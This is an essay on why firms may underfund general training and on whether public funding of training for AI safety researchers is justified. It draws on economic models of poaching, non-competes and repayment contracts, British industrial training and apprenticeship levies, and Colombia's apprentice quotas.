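# Public funding of training for AI safety researchers

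## Why a firm may not pay for skills that its rivals can hire away

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems behave as intended and finding out when they do not. Alignment researchers develop training methods that make a model pursue what its developers and users want. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it reaches an answer. Evaluators build tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Many of these people work at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Others work at universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations.

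AI safety researchers need to program, handle statistics, train and modify large models without wasting expensive computing time, and judge which experiments are worth running. People mostly learn that judgment by working beside someone who already has it. Rival laboratories can use all of these skills, and so can product teams that do no safety work. When a researcher changes jobs, almost the only knowledge that loses its value is knowledge of the old employer's private code and unreleased models. The research also overlaps with ordinary AI development. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some important safety measures may also advance what AI systems can do.

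Economists call training general when the skills are as useful to other employers as to the one that provides it, and specific when only the provider can use them. Most of a safety researcher's training is general, which makes it unclear who should pay for it. A company may spend a year teaching a graduate to do this work and then lose her to a competitor, which gets a skilled researcher without having paid for the teaching. This benefit to the competitor, called the poaching externality, is a standard argument for having governments or groups of rival firms pay for technical training, but economists have disagreed for over a century about how good an argument it is.

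### Pigou's argument and Becker's reply

The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou argued in 1912 that firms lack efficient incentives to train workers, because trained workers can quit for other employers who can use their skills (as summarised by Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999, in *Beyond Becker*, a survey of the economics of training). He published *Wealth and Welfare* that year and later expanded it into *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) (encyclopaedia entry *Pigou, Arthur Cecil*), which repeatedly discusses investments that benefit society more than the investor. One of his examples is rented property, where owners leave maintenance and improvement to occupiers who stay only for a time. An employer is in a similar position to the occupier, because it can pay to improve a worker's skill, but the worker takes that skill along when the job ends. Early writers who followed this line of argument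 recommended government subsidies.

Half a century later the American economist Gary Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, gave reasons to doubt that there was a problem. His examples of general training were a machinist who trains in the army and can then work for a steel or aircraft firm, and a doctor who interns at one hospital and can then practise at another. If many firms compete for such workers, each will bid up to the value of what the worker produces. The wage after training therefore rises by exactly as much as output does, and the firm that provided the training has no gain from which to recover its costs.

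Becker then asked why firms would provide general training at all, and he found the answer in the accounts of the training period. Write MP for what the trainee could produce in that period if she spent all her time working, W for her wage in it, C for the full cost of the training (including the output lost while she learns), and G for the profit the firm will make on her later, when her output exceeds her pay. The firm breaks even when

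MP + G = W + C.

When training is general and employers compete, G is zero, so W = MP − C. The trainee pays the full cost of her training by accepting a low wage while she learns. If she could produce 50,000 dollars' worth of work in a year and the training costs 20,000 dollars, her wage is 30,000 dollars. She is willing to accept this because she later receives the whole return on the training as higher pay.

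Under these assumptions, poaching does no harm. A rival that hires the trained worker pays her the full value of her output, so it gets nothing for free. The worker receives the entire return on her training, so she has an incentive to buy the right amount. Becker observed that a firm that paid for training and then paid trained workers less than the market wage would attract too many trainees and keep too few of them afterwards. He thought the American military's recruiting problems were an example of this, because many of the skills it taught were very useful in civilian jobs.

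Becker's conclusion depends on two conditions, and Acemoglu and Pischke doubt that either holds very often. The worker has to be able to live on the low wage, or borrow. Banks are wary of lending against future earnings, since they cannot repossess a skill or easily tell which borrowers will do well. The employer's promise to train also has to be enforceable. A firm could pay a trainee's wage but assign her ordinary work, and a court would struggle to establish whether she had received the mentoring she accepted lower pay for. Reputation helps a little, but outsiders rarely see how a firm trains people, and a trainee who does badly later may simply have lacked ability. German works councils and outside agencies therefore monitor apprenticeships.

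Some jobs do fit Becker's theory well. Acemoglu and Pischke mention securities brokers, often with business degrees, who work for close to the minimum wage until they qualify, and economists who take a junior post at Harvard when other departments would pay more. A doctoral student in machine learning who lives on a stipend when she could earn an engineer's salary is plausibly also accepting lower pay in return for training.

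A firm in a competitive labour market will not pay for any general training, even when its workers cannot borrow to pay for it themselves. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) shows this in a formal model. However valuable the training would be, the wage after training still equals the worker's output, so the firm has no profit from which to recover the cost.

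### What German apprenticeships cost

German firms seem to pay for general training, though if Becker is right, no firm ever does. An apprentice in Germany follows a prescribed curriculum and sits an examination set by people outside the firm, so the skills are largely general. A trainer at a large bank told Acemoglu and Pischke that apprentices there typically had no time to learn about the bank's own products. But a firm that provides training may not be paying for it, because the apprentice might be covering the cost through low wages, as Becker supposed. Finding out requires comparing what apprentices cost the firm with what they produce.

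The German Federal Institute for Vocational Training surveyed firms in 1991 to estimate their net cost of training an apprentice. The average gross cost, including apprentices' and trainers' pay, materials, equipment and outside courses, was 29,573 German marks per apprentice per year. The institute valued the apprentice's own work at 11,711 marks by asking supervisors how much time apprentices spent on productive jobs and how they compared with skilled workers, then applying a skilled worker's wage. The firm's net cost was the difference, 17,862 marks.

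That figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that part-time trainers count as a cost of training. Many trainers, especially in small workshops, do ordinary work for the rest of the day, and the firm might employ them anyway. Leaving them out lowers the gross cost to 18,051 marks. The second is that skilled workers earn what they produce, since the figure uses a skilled worker's wage to value apprentices' work. Acemoglu and Pischke also try a case in which skilled workers produce twice their wage, a number they admit is arbitrary, which doubles the value of the apprentices' work.

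| Net cost per apprentice, German marks a year, 1991 | All firms | Under 10 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers earn what they produce; all trainers counted | 17,862 | 15,252 | 25,381 |
| Same, part-time trainers left out | 6,340 | 1,646 | 17,886 |
| Skilled workers produce twice their wage; all trainers counted | 6,151 | 3,031 | 15,070 |
| Same, part-time trainers left out | −5,371 | −10,575 | 7,575 |

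The cost is positive for firms with at least 500 employees under every set of assumptions, but for small firms it nearly disappears or becomes a profit. The bottom two rows support Becker less than they appear to, because they describe a country in which employers pay skilled workers half of what they produce. His argument depends on competition between employers, which does not exist in such a country. If wages match output, as he assumes, even the smallest firms lose a little money.

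Margaret Stevens's *Human Capital and Competition* (2012) reviews later work that is more favorable to Becker. Oulton and Steedman argued in 1994 that German apprentices mainly finance their own training by accepting low pay. Mohrenweiser and Zwick found in 2009 that firms make money on apprenticeships in commerce and the trades, where the skills are general and skilled workers do change employers. Manufacturing firms lose money on apprentices, but the skills are more specific and most apprentices stay. This is roughly the pattern Becker would have expected, and it considerably weakens the German case against him.

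Evidence from elsewhere still suggests that employers pay for training. Stevens cites an international survey in which American workers reported that they financed 10 per cent of their work-related training themselves, employers 85 per cent and government 6 per cent; in Britain the workers' share was 2 per cent. Respondents may well not have counted a lower wage during training as a payment. But according to Acemoglu and Pischke, most studies that looked for a lower wage did not find one, and those that did usually found that it was too small to cover the cost of the training. In two American data sets, employers who described their training as useful to other firms also reported productivity gains about ten times as large as the accompanying wage gains. The productivity measures were subjective, so the factor of ten deserves little weight. It is easier to believe that wages rose less than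 productivity, which could help explain why a firm might pay for training that its rivals can also use.

### Wages that rise more slowly than output

Acemoglu and Pischke's model has two periods. In the first, the worker trains and produces nothing, and in the second she works. An amount of training τ costs c(τ), the worker then produces f(τ), and the firm has to pay her w(τ) to keep her. All the training is general, so she would be just as productive anywhere else. The best amount of training for society is where c′(τ), the cost of a little more training, equals f′(τ), the output it adds.

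A firm that pays for the training looks at its own profit, f(τ) − w(τ) − c(τ), and so it trains up to the point where

c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ).

In words, the firm adds training as long as the extra output, minus the extra pay it will have to offer, covers the extra cost. In a competitive market f and w are the same, so the right-hand side is zero, which is Becker's result.

For the right-hand side to be positive, pay must rise less with skill than output does, so that the gap between them widens. Economists call this wage compression. Low wages alone don't give a firm a reason to train. Suppose a firm pays every worker 20 less than she produces, because workers will give up 20 to avoid the trouble of changing jobs. The firm makes 20 on each worker, trained or not, so it has power over its workers but no reason to pay for their training.

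Even a firm that pays for training will choose a lower level of training, τ, than is best for society whenever training raises the wage at all. If workers can pay too, and each side decides its contribution separately, Acemoglu and Pischke find that whichever side wants more training pays the full cost and the other pays nothing. Neither side takes into account the benefit to the other. Turnover further reduces how much training the firm will pay for. If the firm and the worker part with probability q for reasons unrelated to training, the firm profits from the training only with probability 1 − q, and its condition becomes c′(τ) = (1 − q)(f′(τ) − w′(τ)).

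One reason wages might be compressed is that changing jobs and replacing workers both take time and money. A worker and her employer are therefore better off together than apart, and they bargain over how to split the gain. If the bargain gives the worker 60 per cent of her output, training that raises output by 60 raises her pay by 36, and the firm keeps the other 24. This can happen even if she negotiates well, because the firm gets a share of any increase in output.

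Another reason is that the current employer knows things that rivals do not. It may know how much training the worker really received, in which case other firms will not pay for skills they cannot verify. Or it may know how able the worker is. *Why Do Firms Train?* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1996) models this second case. Firms learn about their young workers and lay off the weak ones. The pool of job seekers therefore contains many weak workers, and outside employers, who cannot tell them from strong ones, offer lower wages to everyone in it. A strong worker who leaves would get that lower wage, so her employer can keep her for less than she is worth. If training does more for able people than for others, the employer's margin on her grows with training.

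Acemoglu and Pischke tested this on German apprentices. Young men in West Germany could be drafted after their apprenticeship, and selection was random apart from a fitness check. Later employers knew that a man who left his firm for the army had not left because he was a poor worker, so his wage should not have suffered as other leavers' wages might. Men who left for military service earned more afterwards than those who quit or lost their jobs. They also earned about as much as the men who stayed with the firm that trained them, or slightly more, although the available measures suggested that they were less able. That is hard to explain unless the firms were underpaying the apprentices who stayed.

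Wage compression has other possible sources. Minimum wages and union agreements raise the pay of the least skilled, so training a worker near the wage floor can increase her output without increasing her pay. General skills may also be worth more when combined with firm-specific ones. For example, knowing how to use a piece of software is more valuable to someone who understands her division's goals.

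Comparisons across countries seem to support the theory that wage compression leads firms to pay for training. In the mid-1980s pay was far more unequal in the United States than in Germany, and 71.5 per cent of young German workers received formal training from their firms, against 10.2 per cent of Americans in their first seven years of work. However, the two countries collected the numbers differently, and they differ in many other ways. Studies of minimum wages are closer to a real test, because Becker's theory implies that a wage floor reduces training by preventing trainees from accepting low pay. Acemoglu and Pischke followed young Americans through several increases in state and federal minimum wages between 1987 and 1992 and found no reduction in training. Other studies, using different comparisons, did find a reduction, and the research on unions is also mixed. Compression probably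 can make firms pay for training, but it is much less certain how much training results.

For safety researchers, the sources of wage compression seem to differ in strength. A researcher who has published papers and released code has shown outsiders much of what she can do, so private information should protect her employer less than it protected a German workshop. But her general skills may be worth more at a company whose unreleased models she can study and whose systems she already knows.

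### A worked example

Suppose training a worker costs 30. It raises her output from 100 to 160 and her wage from 80 to 100, and any other firm in the industry would get the same output from her and pay the same wage.

If nobody ever leaves, the firm makes 20 on an untrained worker and 60 on a trained one, before training costs. Training adds 40 and costs 30, so the firm trains. Now suppose half of all workers, trained or not, leave for rivals. The firm's expected profit before training costs falls to 10 on an untrained worker and 30 on a trained one. Training now adds only 20, which is less than its cost of 30, so the firm does not train.

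| Gain from training one worker, before its cost of 30 | Nobody leaves | Half of all workers leave |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that trains | 40 | 20 |
| Rival firms | 0 | 20 |
| The worker | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The total is 60 either way, twice the cost. In the right-hand column it is split three ways, and no one's share is large enough to justify paying for the training alone. The worker would not buy it even with an interest-free loan, because her raise of 20 is less than the training costs, so Becker's remedy of better loan markets would not help here. If wages were fully competitive, her raise would be the full 60, and she would buy the training whatever the departure rate.

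The 20 that rivals gain is the poaching externality. It grows if rivals target trained workers. Suppose half of the trained workers leave and all the untrained ones stay. The firm then expects 30 if it trains a worker and is certain of 20 if it doesn't, so training gains it only 10, while rivals gain 30.

If half of all workers leave, as in the earlier case, a subsidy of more than 10 per trained worker makes the firm willing to train. So does a contract under which the worker pays more than 10 but less than 20 of the cost. If each side pays 15, each ends up 5 better off. The rivals could also contribute through a shared training institution, a body that trains people for several employers, which pay for it jointly or with public money. A government could oblige them to contribute through a training levy, a compulsory charge on employers that funds training, as British governments have done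 at various times since 1964.

All of these arrangements need to allow for firms that would have trained workers anyway. With these numbers, a firm trains unaided when fewer than a quarter of its workers leave, since 40 times three quarters is 30. If a government pays ten firms 11 each to train one worker, and four of them have low enough turnover to have trained unaided, it spends 110 and gets six more trained people, at over 18 each. Those six are the programme's additionality, meaning the part of the training that would not have happened without it. The four low-turnover firms will take the money, and it is not in their interest to tell the government that they didn't need it.

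Acemoglu and Pischke also stress that if nobody outside the firm can observe how much training takes place or how good it is, the firm pockets the subsidy and provides only the training it would have provided anyway. A government can inspect training and certify the results, as Germany does. But in one of the cases above, a firm pays for training because rivals can't verify what its workers know, and certification would remove that reason by letting rivals verify it. The government can also do the teaching itself, but then trainees miss what they would learn from real production work, and the curriculum may fall behind what employers use. An outdated curriculum is likely to be a serious problem in machine learning, where methods change within months.

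### Do the rivals really gain?

Stevens (1994), in *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, showed that underinvestment is worst when competition for workers is intermediate. Too few people get trained, and firms put too much into purely specific training. A rival can profit from poaching only if workers leave often and earn less than they produce, and both are true only at intermediate levels of competition. With no competition, workers never leave, and the firm collects the profit from their skills. Workers collect the full return under perfect competition, so they have the incentive Becker described.

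A numerical example, much simpler than Stevens's model, illustrates the problem. Let x measure competition on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose a share x of workers leave for rival firms after training. Training adds 60 to a worker's output, of which the worker receives 60x and her employer keeps the rest. The training firm then expects to gain 60(1 − x)², and its rivals expect to gain 60x(1 − x), which is greatest when x is 0.5. If training costs 30, the firm pays for it when x is below about 0.29, and the worker pays for it when x is above 0.5. When x is between 0.29 and 0.5, neither will pay for the training alone, even though it is worth twice what it costs.

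Stevens, the OECD and a Swedish parliamentary inquiry have all supplied arguments for subsidising training in the middle range. Moen and Rosen (2002), in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, think it is a mistake to infer that such training should be subsidised. In their model, some firms are good at training people, while others, the poaching firms, are better at using people who already have the skills. Some turnover is desirable because it moves trained workers to where they produce most. Hiring takes time and effort on both sides, and new poaching firms can enter the market whenever it is profitable.

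Their first result is that poaching does no damage if each training firm and its worker can agree on whatever maximises their joint income, for example through a binding long-term contract. The worker then considers what her departure would cost her employer when she looks for a better job, and the two invest in training up to the socially best level.

Where they can't make such an agreement, the training firm waits until the worker has learned and then sets her wage to maximise its profit, which always means paying her less than her output. Experienced workers look too hard for other jobs, and too many poaching firms enter. Training also tends to be too low, though Moen and Rosen can prove this only under extra assumptions. These results resemble Pigou's story, but Moen and Rosen also show that, given the excessive turnover, the amount of training is the best available and a subsidy makes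 society worse off.

In the worked example, rivals gained 20 from another firm's training. In Moen and Rosen's model, that profit attracts more poaching firms, which advertise vacancies and spend money on recruitment until the expected profit from entering is gone. This leaves no gain for a subsidy to capture. Excessive turnover lowers the private return to training, but it lowers the social return by the same amount, because the extra turnover is wasteful. A subsidy would fund more training whose value turnover has already reduced. Moen and Rosen prefer to reduce turnover by taxing poaching firms, with a training subsidy at most as an addition.

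The case against subsidies depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that workers with different levels of training look for jobs in separate markets, so that adding a skilled worker to one doesn't change anyone's chances in another. Moen and Rosen say that complete separation may not be the most accurate description of real labour markets, and that if workers of different skill compete for the same vacancies, training again benefits outsiders and firms provide too little of it. The second assumption is that poaching firms are free to enter the market. Moen and Rosen acknowledge that if the number of these firms is fixed, the case against subsidies may fail when contracts are incomplete.

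The assumption of free entry is questionable for AI. A company needs an enormous amount of computing power to compete with a frontier developer, so existing developers could profit from trained researchers for a long time before new entrants competed that profit away. However, start-ups and research institutes hire from the same pool and are far easier to found. On balance, Stevens's account seems to fit the large companies better, but this is a judgement about market structure, and nobody has measured the size of the externality.

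### Contracts that hold the worker or the money

Firms might be able to keep workers long enough to recover the cost of training them by making it harder to leave. A non-compete clause, for example, forbids a worker to join a competitor for some time after leaving. In the worked example, a clause that cut departures from a half to a fifth would raise the firm's gain from 20 to 32, enough for it to provide the training.

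Ghosh, Morita and Sato (2026), in *Product Market Competition, Labor Mobility, and Firm-Sponsored Training*, modelled non-compete clauses as an increase in the cost of switching employers. Firms in their model train workers, try to poach each other's, and sell competing products. Higher switching costs hurt workers directly but also lead firms to train them more, which makes them more valuable and raises their wages. The wage gain can outweigh the direct harm, so a non-compete can leave workers better off.

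This outcome requires that firms were training too little to begin with, and Ghosh and colleagues show that they may be training too much. Training lowers a firm's production costs, so the firm cuts its prices and its competitors lose sales. The firm ignores that loss, just as it ignores the gain to a competitor who hires its trained worker. When competition for customers is fierce compared with movement between employers, the loss exceeds the gain and firms train more than is best for the industry's profits, though customers benefit from the lower prices. In that case, a non-compete is unlikely to help workers. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that regulators should judge non-competes case by case. They contrast this with the nationwide ban that the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, issued in 2024 and that a federal court set aside before it took effect. For AI companies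 the question is partly moot, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost all non-competes against employees.

Under a training repayment contract, a worker is free to leave, but if she does so within a set time she must repay some of the cost of her training. Suppose the repayment in the worked example is 30 and half of the workers still leave. The firm now expects 20 in extra profit and 15 in repayments, which is 5 more than the cost of the training. The worker expects her raise of 20 less 15 in repayments, so she also gains 5. Any repayment between 20 and 40 leaves both better off. A rival that gains 40 by hiring a trained worker instead of an untrained one could afford to reimburse her. If rivals did so routinely, the poaching externality would mostly disappear, because the poacher would be paying for the training.

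In Moen and Rosen's model, a fee for quitting restores efficient behaviour if it equals the profit the employer loses when the worker leaves. In the example, that fee is 60, twice the cost of the training, and the firm would have to pay the worker more at the start for her to accept it. A smaller fee leaves too much turnover, while a larger one keeps people in jobs when they could do more elsewhere. A firm with a strong bargaining position would be tempted to set the fee too high.

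Repayment contracts face the same two problems as Becker's account. A young researcher who could not have borrowed 30 to buy the training may not have 30 to hand back, and when the firm demands it she may say that the promised training was just ordinary work. The results from Ghosh and colleagues and Moen and Rosen on non-competes and quitting fees are also theoretical, and they leave open how much training either device produces in real firms. Governments use a version of the same bargain called a service obligation, in which a person whose training was paid for must work for a stated kind of employer for a stated time or repay the money. One example is the American cybersecurity scholarship, which requires graduates to work in government.

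### Benefits to people who never hire a researcher

The argument so far applies equally to training welders. Safety research attracts too little money for a second reason, which would remain even if safety researchers never changed jobs.

When a laboratory discovers how to detect that a model is deceiving its users and publishes the method, every other developer can use it, and people with no connection to the laboratory are a little safer. Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out from it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety is largely a public good. A company bears the costs of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to spend little and rely on what others do. They offer a framework for the problem but do not estimate how much companies underspend. The underspending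 is surely smaller for some kinds of safety work, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also easier to sell.

They also distinguish knowledge from the people who produce it. Specialised talent is a private good in the economic sense, because a researcher who works for one laboratory is not working for another, and an employer can keep her to itself. The poaching externality therefore concerns the researchers, and only their findings are a public good.

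Changing the worked example shows how the two problems differ. Suppose the training costs 80, and the trained person's later research is worth 50 to people outside the industry. The firm, its rivals and the worker still gain 60 between them. No levy, repayment contract or non-compete can make them willing to spend 80, because these measures only redistribute the 60. Yet the training is worth 110 to society. Only someone acting for the outsiders, in practice a government or a donor, has a reason to pay the remaining 20.

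Funding training may also be the wrong way to secure the benefit to outsiders. They receive their 50 only if the trained person does safety research, and her general skills let her do other work. Paying for the research itself, through grants or salaried posts, secures the benefit more directly, though grants are of little use if nobody is competent to take them up. If a trainee joins a rival company's product team, she still uses her skills and the economy still gains its 60. That is enough for a government that funded training only to correct for poaching, but one that wanted safer AI systems loses the benefit it paid for.

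## British training levies since 1964

In the 1950s British employers complained of a shortage of skilled workers. To explain it, the government's 1962 White Paper argued, much as Pigou had, that firms may lack an incentive to train people "who, once trained, may leave for other jobs" (quoted in Perrigo, 1972, *The Industrial Training Act and Management Training*).

Parliament responded with the Industrial Training Act 1964, which let the Minister of Labour create a training board for each industry. The Act aimed to increase training, improve its quality and divide its cost more fairly. Employers, trade unions and educators sat on the boards. Each board charged the employers in its industry a levy, usually a percentage of payroll, and paid grants to those whose training met its standards. *Understanding Training Levies* (Gospel and Casey, 2012), a study for a government advisory body, reports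 that 27 boards covered 15 million workers by 1969.

### One firm's levy and grant

Stringer's (1986) doctoral thesis on British training policy gives the rates that several boards charged in 1971. The board for ceramics and glass exempted the first £6,000 of a firm's payroll and charged between 0.75 and 1.5 per cent of the rest, depending on the branch of the industry. A pottery with a payroll of £206,000 would have owed £3,000 at the highest rate. If it could train some apprentices for £5,000 and receive a £4,000 grant, the training would cost it £1,000 after the grant.

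| Pounds a year | Trains nobody | Trains apprentices |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of training | 0 | 5,000 |
| Grant | 0 | −4,000 |
| Total cost to the firm | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The pottery owes the levy whether or not it trains apprentices, so only the grant affects its decision. The grant cuts the extra cost of training from £5,000 to £1,000. If the pottery expects to make £3,000 from the apprentices before rivals hire them away, it will train them only if it gets the grant.

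Under this arrangement, firms that poach trained workers pay the same rate as other firms. A rival that hires ten of the pottery's former apprentices owes the same percentage as a firm that employs only unskilled labourers. The levy makes firms that don't train contribute, but it is less precisely targeted than the tax on poaching firms that Moen and Rosen prefer.

### Training for the sake of the grant

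Stringer is sure that training increased in the Act's first five or six years, but she questions how much of it industry needed. Many boards started paying grants before working out which skills their industries were short of. A firm that trained more than the average could collect more than it paid in, and larger firms in particular set out to do so. In 1967 over a fifth of construction establishments received between two and four times their levy, and one firm received twelve times its levy. The construction board eventually needed an £8 million loan from the government.

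Employers told the Confederation of British Industry, their main lobby group, that many firms were hiring training officers, or giving existing staff that title, mostly to fill in the forms. Firms that lost staff quickly had more new people to train, so the grants could reward bad employers. Some of the increase in training would also have happened anyway. One trade association pointed out that training in its industry was already growing before the industry had a training board.

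The evidence on quality is weaker still. In 1969 the responsible minister, Barbara Castle, claimed "hard evidence" of improvement, but her evidence was that the boards had published over 120 sets of training recommendations. There was no measure of whether trainees had learned more. The boards also lacked people competent to judge training, and themselves poached some training officers from firms by offering better pay. Gospel and Casey read the early research a little more favourably than Stringer does, particularly on quality, but they found no statistical evaluation behind it.

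Small firms objected most. Policymakers had thought of them as the typical poachers, so they predictably disliked paying, but they also had to fill in complicated forms, and releasing one worker for a course is harder for a firm with ten employees than for one with a thousand. By one estimate, some 5,000 firms paid the levy and never tried to claim anything back. When Perrigo sent questionnaires to 436 firms with up to about 250 employees, 99 chief executives replied, and most of them would have left the system if they could, though annoyed employers may well have been more likely to reply.

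By 1971, 20 of the 24 boards that dealt with small firms had conceded exemptions, lower rates for some employers, or both. This made the system more bearable, but it also let many of the supposed poachers stop contributing. Most boards had set their levies too low from the start to cover the full cost of training, and Stringer concludes that they effectively gave up on spreading that cost.

### Why construction kept its board

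A new Act in 1973 required Parliament's express approval for any levy above 1 per cent of payroll and let firms apply for exemption on loose terms. In engineering, firms employing 58 per cent of the workforce were exempt by 1974/75, and the figure among larger firms reached 85 per cent two years later. Gospel and Casey note that large firms still often claimed money from the boards. The Conservative government elected in 1979 wanted to leave training to individual employers. It closed boards through the 1980s, and in 1988 it announced that it would close all the rest except those for construction and engineering construction (the building of plants such as refineries).

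In *Better Training for Faster Growth*, a talk to Treasury officials, Pemberton (2014) judged that the 1964 Act "failed to fulfil the hopes placed in it". He partly blamed the Ministry of Labour, which could not decide whether to direct industry or cooperate with it. But governments had little evidence about the boards' effects when they set them up, and not much more when they closed them.

Construction employers lobbied to keep their levy. Building workers move from project to project, up to a third are self-employed, and the large builders hire much of their labour through subcontractors. A builder therefore can't count on keeping an apprentice for long, and knows it will need workers trained by someone else. In 2010 the construction board charged 0.5 per cent on wages and 1.5 per cent on payments to subcontractors who supplied only labour. A builder that spent £1 million on each paid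 £20,000, £15,000 of it for workers it did not employ. This comes closer to charging firms for training that others provided than a levy on wages alone would.

The board raised £167.4 million that year and spent £4.3 million, under 3 per cent, on collecting the levy and processing grants. Running such a scheme therefore need not be very expensive, though these figures leave out the time employers spend on paperwork. The board paid £113.2 million in training grants, more than half of it for apprentices. Firms too small to owe any levy claimed £21.9 million.

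Whether the levy produced more training is less certain. Gospel and Casey interviewed 26 employers in three industries, and most said that they trained more because of their levy. But the interviews lasted only about twenty minutes, and the levy bodies had supplied the lists of employers. As of 2012 no one had studied any British levy statistically, and two statistical studies of Dutch levies did not find that they encouraged training. The better evidence for the construction levy is that the board has to show, at least every three years, that most of the employers likely to pay it support it, so they evidently thought that it benefited them.

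### The apprenticeship levy and its successor

In April 2017 the government introduced the apprenticeship levy on large employers in every industry. It takes 0.5 per cent of an employer's payroll, less an allowance of £15,000, so only employers with payrolls above £3 million pay. An employer with a payroll of £10 million owes £35,000 a year. In England the money goes into an online account that the employer can spend on training and assessing apprentices, but not on their wages. At first the government added 10 per cent, and employers lost any money they had not spent within two years. Unspent money helped to fund apprentices at smaller firms.

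The 1964 boards could pay a firm several times what it had paid in levy. The 2017 scheme is more like a compulsory savings account that an employer can use only for apprenticeships. A company with money left in its account pays nothing more for the next apprenticeship course, so if it was already going to pay for a similar course, it has a strong incentive to turn that course into an apprenticeship.

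Official statistics for England show that 494,900 people started apprenticeships in 2016/17 and 375,800 in 2017/18, a fall of 24 per cent. The levy is one possible cause, but the government was also tightening the rules on what counted as an apprenticeship and asking smaller employers to pay a tenth of the training cost. There were still only about 340,000 starts in 2023/24. Higher-level apprenticeships, those above the standard of school-leaving exams, rose from about 7 per cent of starts in 2016/17 to more than a third in 2023/24.

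People aged 25 and over already made up 46 per cent of starters before the levy, so the shift towards older trainees was smaller than critics sometimes suggest. But the number of starters under 19 fell from about 123,000 to about 78,000 between 2016/17 and 2022/23.

Some of the growth at higher levels came from relabelling. Ofsted, the English inspectorate of schools and training, reported in 2018 that employers were relabelling existing graduate schemes as apprenticeships. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that levy payers were replacing their own professional training in fields such as accountancy and management with apprenticeships. Neither body established how much of the total this was, so it is unknown how much extra training the levy produced.

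The Labour government that took office in 2024 is replacing the apprenticeship levy with a growth and skills levy, which lets employers spend the money on a wider range of training. In August 2025 the government cut the minimum length of an apprenticeship from twelve months to eight and introduced foundation apprenticeships for young people. It also planned to fund some much shorter courses from April 2026. Since January 2026 the levy has paid for new master's-level apprenticeships only if the apprentice is under 22, with exceptions up to 24 for people who grew up in care or have certain special educational needs. Employers can still pay for anyone else's themselves.

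That probably removes much relabelled professional training, and it leaves more money for school leavers. It also withdraws the subsidy from the level closest to research. England has a master's-level apprenticeship for AI specialists, but few people are ready to start it at 21.

### When a levy corrects the problem

Bornemann (2005), in *Spillovers in Vocational Training*, modelled a levy that the German parliament was then considering. The bill set a target of seven apprentices for every hundred employees. Firms below the target would pay, and firms above it would receive money. If z is the subsidy for an additional apprentice, q the target ratio, A the number of apprentices and N the number of skilled employees, the firm receives

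z(A − qN).

With a subsidy of €10,000 and a target of 7 per cent, a firm with 100 skilled employees and ten apprentices gets €30,000. With seven apprentices it breaks even, and with none it pays €70,000. The formula is equivalent to a subsidy of €10,000 for each apprentice combined with a tax of €700 on each skilled employee.

In Bornemann's model, two firms compete for skilled workers and pay them less than the value of what they produce. If the firms are equally productive, half of the people one firm trains end up at the other. Both firms train the socially best number of people if they receive a subsidy for each trainee equal to the profit the rival firm can expect to make from that trainee.

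Real firms differ in productivity, and the less productive ones lose more of their trainees, so they need larger subsidies. A government would have to know each firm's future productivity to set the right amounts, and firms would have a reason to understate it. A single rate leaves some firms training too little and others too much. Bornemann shows that a small uniform subsidy would still do more good than harm if raising the money had no side effects.

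But a levy raises its money by taxing employment. In the model, firms cut wages by the full amount of the tax, and some skilled people stop working. The levy is worthwhile only if the extra training is worth more than the lost work, and theory alone doesn't show whether it is. Bornemann thought the case for the German levy rather weak and suggested looking at repayment contracts instead. He acknowledges that his result about wages depends on assuming that firms can't pass the tax on to customers. It also seems unlikely that many people would give up a skilled job over a levy of half a per cent. The problem with uniform subsidies is harder to dismiss, and there is evidence about it from Colombia.

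### Compulsory apprentices in Colombia

In 2003 Colombia began requiring firms to take apprentices. A firm with 15 to 29 full-time workers had to have at least one, a firm with 30 to 49 had to have at least two, and larger firms had to have one more for every further 20 workers. Firms could take up to twice the minimum. They could pay apprentices between 50 and 75 per cent of the normal minimum wage, depending on the stage of training. A firm that didn't want apprentices could instead pay the government a fee equal to the full minimum wage for each required apprentice it didn't take.

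In *Unwilling to train?*, a 2020 working paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2022, Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold studied what manufacturers did. They divided nine branches of manufacturing by the share of professional staff with higher education. The low-skill group included textiles, food and wood products, and the high-skill group included chemicals and machinery.

Firms' responses to the steps in the quota revealed which of them wanted apprentices. A firm with 29 workers had to take one apprentice, while a firm with 30 had to take two but was allowed four. Before the reform, the number of firms at these sizes was not unusual. Afterwards, high-skill firms clustered just below the thresholds, and those that adjusted their size shed up to about two workers to get there. Low-skill firms clustered exactly at the thresholds, having added one or two workers so that they could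 take more apprentices.

| Firms with at least 15 workers, 2003–2009 | Low-skill sectors | High-skill sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Took no apprentices | 0.3% | 63.6% |
| Took the minimum | 26.9% | 31.9% |
| Took a number in between | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Took the maximum | 65.4% | 1.5% |

The law greatly increased the number of apprentices in manufacturing, from fewer than 1,000 just before the reform to more than 15,000 just after it. But 77 per cent of them trained in low-skill sectors. Among high-skill firms, 58 per cent chose to pay fees and train nobody, even though the fee was higher than an apprentice's minimum wage.

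Caicedo and colleagues explain this by the time apprentices take up. They estimate that, after subtracting the cost of teaching, an apprentice's contribution was about a quarter of a regular worker's in an average low-skill firm and slightly negative in an average high-skill firm. Poaching was probably not the main obstacle, since in later records about three quarters of apprentices stayed with the firm that trained them.

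They also simulated replacing the quotas with a uniform training subsidy funded by a payroll tax, in effect a levy with grants. Total training was similar, but even more of it took place in low-skill sectors. Letting high-skill firms pay apprentices less worked better because it adjusted the price of training to its cost.

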